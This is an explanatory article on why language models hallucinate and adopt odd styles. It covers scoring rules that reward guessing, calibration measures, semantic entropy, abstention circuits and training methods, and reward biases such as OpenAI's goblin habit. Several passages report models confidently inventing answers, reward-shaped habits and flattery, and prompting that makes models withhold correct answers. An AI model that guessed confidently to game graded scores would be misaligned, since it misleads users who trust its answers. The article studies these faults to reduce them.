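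If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. A model that answers "September 10" to every question about an unknown birthday will score about one point per 365 questions, while a model that admits it doesn't know will score none.

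Most of the tests that developers compete on work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, an unhelpful reply should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

OpenAI's preprint compares hallucination with a fault of tone. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", one new test for that word can fix the habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's score on any other test. Hallucination is harder to fix with a new test, because a model that learns to abstain scores better on that test but loses points on nearly all the others.

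OpenAI acknowledges that scores can't change a model by themselves. They affect it through developers, who use them to choose training data, methods and which version to release. That seems plausible, but the paper's evidence is mostly that companies advertise these scores, and it doesn't show how many false answers would disappear if they stopped. Companies also don't always follow the incentive. The older o4-mini does slightly better than GPT-5-mini on one well-known accuracy test because it guesses where GPT-5-mini abstains, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway.

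### Putting a price on wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a threshold t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty makes the threshold come out right. A model with probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. That is more than zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. So answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

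At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

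The choice of the threshold t can reverse a ranking. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong, and o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, o3 leads by 12 points per hundred questions. The two tie when t is about 0.41. At 0.75, o3 scores −40 and o1 scores −1, so o1 is far ahead, though answering no questions would have scored slightly better, at 0. Neither model was told about a penalty, and both might have answered differently if they had been.

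That is why Kalai and colleagues want the rule stated in the question. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several national exams, but if the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be. The researchers also want the rule added to the popular tests, since a separate test for hallucinations is easy to ignore.

Their February 2026 experiment applied a simple safeguard to 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores per question under ordinary grading with no rule stated, then with a stated penalty of 1.

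| Model | Ordinary grading | Ordinary, with safeguard | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers for all four models. Even so, every model scored lower with it under ordinary grading, though higher under the stated penalty. A developer who relied on the ordinary scores would have rejected the safeguard. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without it, even though the penalty was stated in the questions. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time, so stating the penalty does not eliminate overconfidence.

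The experiment compares ways of scoring existing models. Nobody retrained a model under the new rule, so the claim that doing so would reduce hallucinations remains a prediction. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question, and that the right threshold varies. A wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous, while one about an acronym is only a nuisance. A model that behaves well when the question states the penalty still has to work out the stakes when it doesn't.

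### What the argument assumes

The birthday theorem treats each answer as a random draw, unrelated to any other. Real facts are rarely that random. A person's name gives some clue to their age and country, and their profession can narrow down where they studied. A model can use such clues to beat chance, so for many facts the minimum error rate will be lower than the singleton rate suggests.

The theorem also assumes that people's questions have the same mix of subjects as the training text. OpenAI's preprint calls this assumption unrealistic and says to expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. That seems right if people mostly ask about obscure subjects. But if they mostly ask about well-known ones, such as Einstein, the model will make fewer errors than the theorem predicts, because fewer questions will involve facts it hasn't learned.

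According to the preprint, hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", not for all language models as some writers have concluded. Its trivial counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most of what people want from a chatbot. The theorem doesn't establish how much usefulness a model must give up to become reliable, which is the harder problem.

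Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether poor calibration alone could keep a model from hallucinating. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, they proved that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Poor calibration therefore helps only if it stops the model from saying anything new. They also showed that more training data will not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. Kalai and Vempala's weakest assumptions had left open the possibility that it would.

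This result applies to facts like what someone ate for lunch or when their birthday is, and does not limit what a model can calculate or prove. It assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so a model in this setting has no way to work out which ones are. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly compare two numbers it has never seen together, and Kalai and Vempala explicitly set such facts aside.

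Looking things up is a more useful way to avoid these errors. A model that can find a birthday on a web page no longer lacks that fact, and Kalai and Vempala thought their result justified consulting a database even if it held nothing beyond the training text. But a search can find nothing, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when that happens. The OpenAI research model that made up companies' earnings had been unable to find them, although OpenAI's account does not establish that grading was the reason it made them up. Searching the web also does not help a model count the letters in a word.

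### Teaching a model to answer without knowing

Even with perfect tests, a developer could accidentally teach a model to make things up. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning may contain facts that the model did not learn in pre-training, and researchers had long suspected that training on such answers teaches it to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts, using models that had to answer from memory. The models learned the new facts much more slowly than facts that fitted what they already knew, and as they learned them, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. The increase therefore came late in training, which suggests that stopping earlier would avoid much of it. The results also suggest that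 fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge and works better for teaching a model to use what it already knows.

Later work offers some idea of the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they saw for unfamiliar questions in training. If those answers were confident and specific, the model's answers will be too. The paper also reports a finding that newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that had just learned a new mayor's name might then be more likely to give that name when asked about another town.

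Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, one closely linked to the guessing argument. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, wrote mathematics problems that have no answer because information is missing or ambiguous. A simple example would be asking how long a train takes to reach the next town without giving the distance. Standard reinforcement training could cut the rate at which models refused such problems by more than 80%, and the models confidently made up answers instead.

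A likely reason is that the usual training problems all have solutions, and a program rewards only correct answers. Refusing therefore never earns a reward, just as it earns no points on a test graded right or wrong, but here the reward directly changes the model's weights. This is better evidence that rewards can produce guessing than the survey of leaderboards. It might also help explain why o3 abstained so much less than o1 on PersonQA, but OpenAI did not identify a cause, and the two models differ in other ways.

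When Shi and colleagues made unanswerable problems 10% of the training mixture, the models regained much of their tendency to refuse and lost very little accuracy on solvable problems. This fix may not carry over easily to questions about birthdays. A careful reader can see that the train problem omits the distance, but a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't show whether the date was in the model's training data. To abstain when it should, the model would need some way to detect gaps in its own memory.

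## Can a model tell what it does not know?

A model can tell what it does not know to some extent. Models tend to assign lower probabilities to the answers they get wrong, and researchers can often detect from a model's internal activity that a question has no answer before the model has written a word. But these signals do not always affect what the model writes, and they are weakest for mistakes it makes consistently.

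### Scoring confidence

Suppose three invented models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. They differ only in how confident they are.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| B | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| C | 95% | 10 | 6 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers into bands of similar confidence, usually ten. It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, then averages the gaps, with more weight for bands that hold more answers:

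ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Model A's ECE is 0, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Model C's is |0.95 − 0.6| = 0.35. Model B's is 0.5 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.05.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance from the confidence:

Brier = average of (confidence − outcome)²

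Lower scores are better. Model A scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, and model C scores (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²)/10 = 0.36. Model B scores (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.085, by far the best, although its ECE is slightly worse than A's.

Model B does well because its confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. In an experiment in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained only to reduce its ECE reached almost zero by moving towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy. ECE also depends on the choice of bands. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 10%, and is right half the time at each level. Its ECE is 0.4 with two bands and 0 with one.

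A model can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and only (q − p)² depends on q, so the model does best by stating q = p.

Another common measure, AUROC, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Models A and C score 0.5, which is no better than chance, and model B scores 0.92.

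### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers get these confidence figures from four main places.

Token probabilities require the least extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer for six small open models and got AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.86. But a model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so a low average can reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the city. Companies also often keep the probabilities of their commercial models private.

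A user can get a model's stated confidence without special access by asking for a percentage. But the percentage is also generated text, and the model may have learned to write "95%" by imitating its training text, much as it learned to write "was born on".

Checking whether repeated answers to the same question agree can also show what a model doesn't know, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Kalai and colleagues tested a minimal version that abstains when two answers differ. This method takes extra computation, and it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

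A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Training one requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong. Probes often do worse on kinds of question that were not in their training data.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure whether a model's answers to the same question agree in meaning, rather than in wording. They wanted to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

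1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the ten answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, which is −Σ P × ln P, where P is the probability of each group.

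If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six answers are G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30. A system can abstain or warn the user when the entropy is above a threshold.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, and a probe both scored 0.69. P(True), a method that gives the model an answer and measures the probability it assigns to "True", scored 0.70.

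Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong when compatible answers differ in detail. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, the study's term for an arbitrary error.

Applying semantic entropy to longer texts takes more steps. Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. But, as they acknowledge, semantic entropy still can't detect a misconception that the model learned from its training text and repeats consistently.

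### What post-training does to calibration

P(True) comes from an earlier Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But replacing one option with "none of the above" substantially reduced both accuracy and calibration.

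Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they would get a question right. They called this P(IK), short for "I know". A model trained to do this on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities for those questions were poorly calibrated. The estimate rose when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer.

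P(IK) might only reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, the researchers compared two similarly capable models trained on different text. Each predicted its own results slightly better than the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge.

Most of these were base models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was clearly less well calibrated after post-training than before. Even so, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found GPT-4 better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability.

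In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for why base models are well calibrated and why that calibration is lost. Their argument resembles the one about δ in the OpenAI preprint, but applies to meanings instead of single texts. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers meaning "Paris" across a set of questions, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. Pre-training should then lower that 70%.

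To make the adjustment, the model must be able to estimate which answer it will give before it starts writing. That is feasible for a short answer, but much harder if the model will reason for several paragraphs first. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted good calibration only for base models that answer directly. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step were not.

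Some of the damage to calibration is easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that preference-trained models looked miscalibrated, but that changing the temperature, a setting that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, largely fixed this on several tests. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a similar adjustment reduced a preference-trained model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, and further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024. So preference training may exaggerate a model's probabilities while preserving much of its information about which answers are right.

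### How well current models state their confidence

Most users of commercial models can see only a model's stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15 models with 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were spatial puzzles or required precise calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that are almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

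Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and four other models also did worse than guessing. One human volunteer, who had a minute per question and access to the internet, scored 0.105.

The researchers concluded that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but its Brier score matches Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, so comparing those two gives only weak evidence for the conclusion. The models that did worse than guessing despite reasonable accuracy are stronger evidence.

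More reasoning seemed to help up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one (lower is better). On the almost unknowable questions, the strongest models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that, so they were too cautious.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was far too confident in a different test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answered questions as agents and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When the relevant evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a rating of at least 90. Those 118 ratings averaged 98.4, but only 81.4% of the answers were right. Across all 123 answers, its ECE works out at about 0.19.

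The results were almost the same without buried evidence, so the difficulty of finding the evidence does not explain the gap. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and slightly overconfident in the harder one. A user could therefore learn something from Fable 5's ratings, but very little from GPT-5.6 Sol's, which hardly varied.

### What happens inside the model

A model could state high confidence because it contains no information about how likely it is to be wrong, or because its answers don't reflect that information. Research on models' internals increasingly supports the second explanation, at least for some kinds of question.

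*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into simpler patterns called features. Some features were active when the model recognised an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. Adjusting these features could make the model refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about unfamiliar ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing recognition mechanism.

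In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in one of the company's Claude models. The model declined to answer by default, and a familiar name switched off the refusal. If the name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person, the refusal can still switch off, and the model can then make up the rest.

Stated confidence seems to be partly separate from such signals. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the pattern of internal activity that tracks whether an answer is right with the pattern that tracks the confidence percentage the model states. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.04. Adjusting the stated percentage to match the accuracy signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, so the models' internal activity contained better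 information than their stated percentages.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model comes to answer a question or abstain. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

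Nguyen and colleagues took each model's highest score for a first token that would begin a normal answer and subtracted its highest score for one that would begin something like "I don't know". A positive result indicates that the model will answer, and this matched what the models did 97.6% of the time.

The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, the difference was still positive, meaning the model was about to answer. This share ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

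To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block, the two main kinds of component in these networks. They tuned the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then repeated the tuning twice, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed open despite pressure to close, they classed its component as favouring an answer, and if it stayed closed despite pressure to open, as favouring abstention. In a typical model, about 5% of components fell into either class.

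The components that favoured answering generally acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted late and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the latter up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

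Removing the components that supposedly favour answering made models answer more often, which complicates this account. Almost 32% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, compared with 3.4% in the other direction. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. This explanation fits the accompanying fall in AUROC, but it means the components do more than push the model to answer.

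The researchers also trained a small network to make the decision from these components' activity. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points above the model's own preference. It also reduced refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two datasets not used in its training, the average gain was 6.9 points.

Semantic entropy did poorly in the same comparison, with an average AUROC of about 0.53 over the ten models, barely better than chance. A likely reason is that a model can give the same unfounded answer to an unanswerable question every time. Semantic entropy and the circuit may therefore detect different faults. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the circuit on wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the chatbot's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so their results don't establish that it would have caught those errors.

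### Training a model to use what it has

Reading a model's internals is impractical for most users, so several groups have tried to make models express uncertainty or abstain. Most of these methods also make models withhold some correct answers. Penalizing wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues proposed, is one way to decide when losing those correct answers is worthwhile.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to answer every question and state its confidence. Each answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the Brier score is then subtracted to give the reward. A right answer at 90% confidence therefore gets 0.99, a wrong one at 90% gets −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% gets −0.01.

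Under this rule, a model earns nothing by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. A model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p², so any answer with some chance of being right earns more. Damani and colleagues prove that the rule rewards both the best available answer and an honest confidence figure.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 63.0% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Training with the new reward reached 62.1% with an ECE of 0.03, but responses averaged 249 tokens instead of 92. On six other datasets, ordinary training raised the ECE from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. An ECE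 of 0.21 is still poor, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. They used Qwen3-14B and required 65% or 85% confidence. Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across three runs. The selector did better on trivia questions. It showed answers to 30.9% of them, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on P(True), adjusted on a separate set of answers, showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

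An unadjusted P(True) filter working on the same answers let through about 46 right answers and 25 wrong ones per 100 questions, while the selector let through about 26 right and 4 or 5 wrong. The selector therefore removed most of the errors but also withheld at least 19 right answers. On a second dataset of questions from Google searches, 43% of the answers the selector let through were wrong, and under the study's scoring rule the model would have scored better by never answering.

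Both the selector and most training for abstention need questions with known answers. Asaria and colleagues tried to train models to abstain without them, using token probabilities to find the questions a model was least confident about. They then trained the model to answer "I'm not sure" to those questions and to repeat its own answers to the rest. Across six models, they detected no difference in the rate of wrong answers between this method and training with marked answers.

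For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but the model then answered only 38% of questions. If the original model answered everything, the trained model gave about 38 fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer right ones per 100 questions. The paper also reports about seven useful abstentions for every wasted one. None of its six models has a ratio close to that at the settings used in the main comparison, so the figure presumably comes from a setting at which the models answered more questions. The method also did not correct many confident errors, because a model trained to repeat its own confident answers will repeat the wrong ones too.

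### Asking for abstention in the prompt

Prompting alone, without further training, can change how often a model abstains. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, told them the points for each outcome, and gave them principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" 0.4. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to count the right answers it had withheld.

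The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The confidence cutoff shows the answers with the highest stated confidence, up to the number of questions that I-CALM answered.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when unsure | 29% | 22% | 47% |
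| Confidence cutoff | 56% | 32% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |

Simply telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when unsure made it withhold more than half of its right answers. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of questions. I-CALM avoided this over-abstention, although the confidence cutoff worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by 28.7% on average over the best comparable method. They scored quality by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of right answers kept, then subtracting 1. The score was about 8% lower than with that method for GPT-5 mini, but about 16% higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and about 78% higher for Llama.

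GPT-5 mini does not seem to use the announced points to calculate whether it should answer. With the original points, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. Deducting 100 points for a wrong answer raises that threshold to 99.4%, yet this penalty barely changed the model's results. When abstaining earned 40 points, answering could never score higher, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right. The points seem to encourage abstaining only in a general way, so a user can't rely on them to set a precise level of caution.

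### Leaving doubtful claims out of long answers

Declining to answer a question makes less sense when the answer would contain twenty claims and most of them would be true. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable. The models then write a final answer that omits or de-emphasizes the unreliable material. To create training examples, the researchers checked the claims in each step against web searches and had GPT-5 revise the original answers based on the results.

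The score combines the share of claims supported by evidence with the number of supported claims, so a very short answer does badly. Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training with guidance from a stronger model. A version trained to abstain scored only 30.2, because it lost so much correct material.

Removing doubtful material from the training examples raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000, so about a fifth of the remaining claims still lacked support. The labels also apply to whole reasoning steps, so true claims can be removed along with false ones in the same step.

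## Why do new models develop an odd tone?

Most of the evidence suggests that odd tone comes from post-training. A base model can imitate almost any style in its training text, and post-training then rewards some styles more than others. Developers choose some of those rewards, while others result from how people and models grade answers. A slight preference for one style in the grading can become an obvious pattern in the trained model's writing.

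### The goblins

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI explains why in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

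The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of it was in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response used the word about 78 times as often as any other response.

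The system prompt explains part of that, but not why mentions kept rising from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model produced during reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets.

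OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit stays in the setting that produced it. The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because the model's practice answers mentioned goblins more and more often and OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

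OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction never to talk about the creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026).

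This is good evidence, because OpenAI could examine the reward scores, the word counts during training and the training data itself. It did not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would be the most direct test. OpenAI also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins, and it allows that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

### Bold type, lists and length

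Graders can favour a format just as they can favour a word. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had several models choose between pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, with 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge would pick the version with the feature about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, picked it 89.5% of the time for bold type, 88.75% for an affirmative tone, 86.75% for emojis and 75.75% for lists.

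The evidence about people is weaker. In about 50,000 votes by users of a public site that compares models, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. The winners also had more bold type, lists and exclamation marks. But the answers also differed in content, so some of the longer ones may have won because they were better.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then tested how little bias it takes to affect training. After removing every list from the comparisons, they trained a reward model on them, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding roughly one comparison in 700 that favoured a list raised this to 71.5%, and one in 140 raised it to 77.5%. Adding one comparison in 140 that favoured bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

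Next they used these reward models to train a small Llama model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less so. The Llama model already used a lot of bold type and lists, and it used more of both after training, even with the reward model that had no added comparisons. The researchers think this happens because a model can add bold type more easily than it can improve what it says, so when both are rewarded, the formatting changes first.

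The researchers controlled the amount of bias, so their experiment shows that a small preference in a grader can produce a visible habit. It can't show how much of a 2026 model's formatting comes from such a preference. OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's flattery on a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, which suggests that warmth can grow in a similar way when the graders are ordinary users.

### A taste for the familiar

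Graders may also prefer phrasing simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and text that is easy to process. To measure familiarity, the researchers used the probability that a base model gives to an answer, and they assumed that a human rating works like this, apart from some random noise:

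rating = true quality + α × log(base model's probability)

If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but people could still rate one as more helpful. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both are very unlikely to be due to chance.

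Preference training usually balances the reward against a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. When several answers are equally good, the ideal result of such training gives each one a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power γ, where

γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6 and the first joke's share rises to 0.6⁶/(0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶), or 92%, only because it was slightly more typical to begin with.

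The algebra follows from the assumptions, and the bias in the ratings seems real, but equally correct answers aren't always equally good. Familiar wording is often clearer, and in those cases the raters were right to prefer it. The measured α also can't be put straight into the formula, because it is based on probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Typicality bias is therefore a well-supported explanation for why models' answers become less varied, but the size of its effect on any real model is uncertain.

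### The same answer ten times

The narrowing is easy to observe. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 1,100 open-ended requests, ten times each, and counted the answers that differed enough for a user to benefit from seeing both. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers in ten tries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five published replies, while eight of the researchers each named a different car.

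Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers on average with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. Hu and colleagues see this as another kind of miscalibration, in which the spread of a model's answers doesn't match the range of valid ones. They cite a small Mistral model that produced the name "Avery" 40 times more often than it occurs in the US population.

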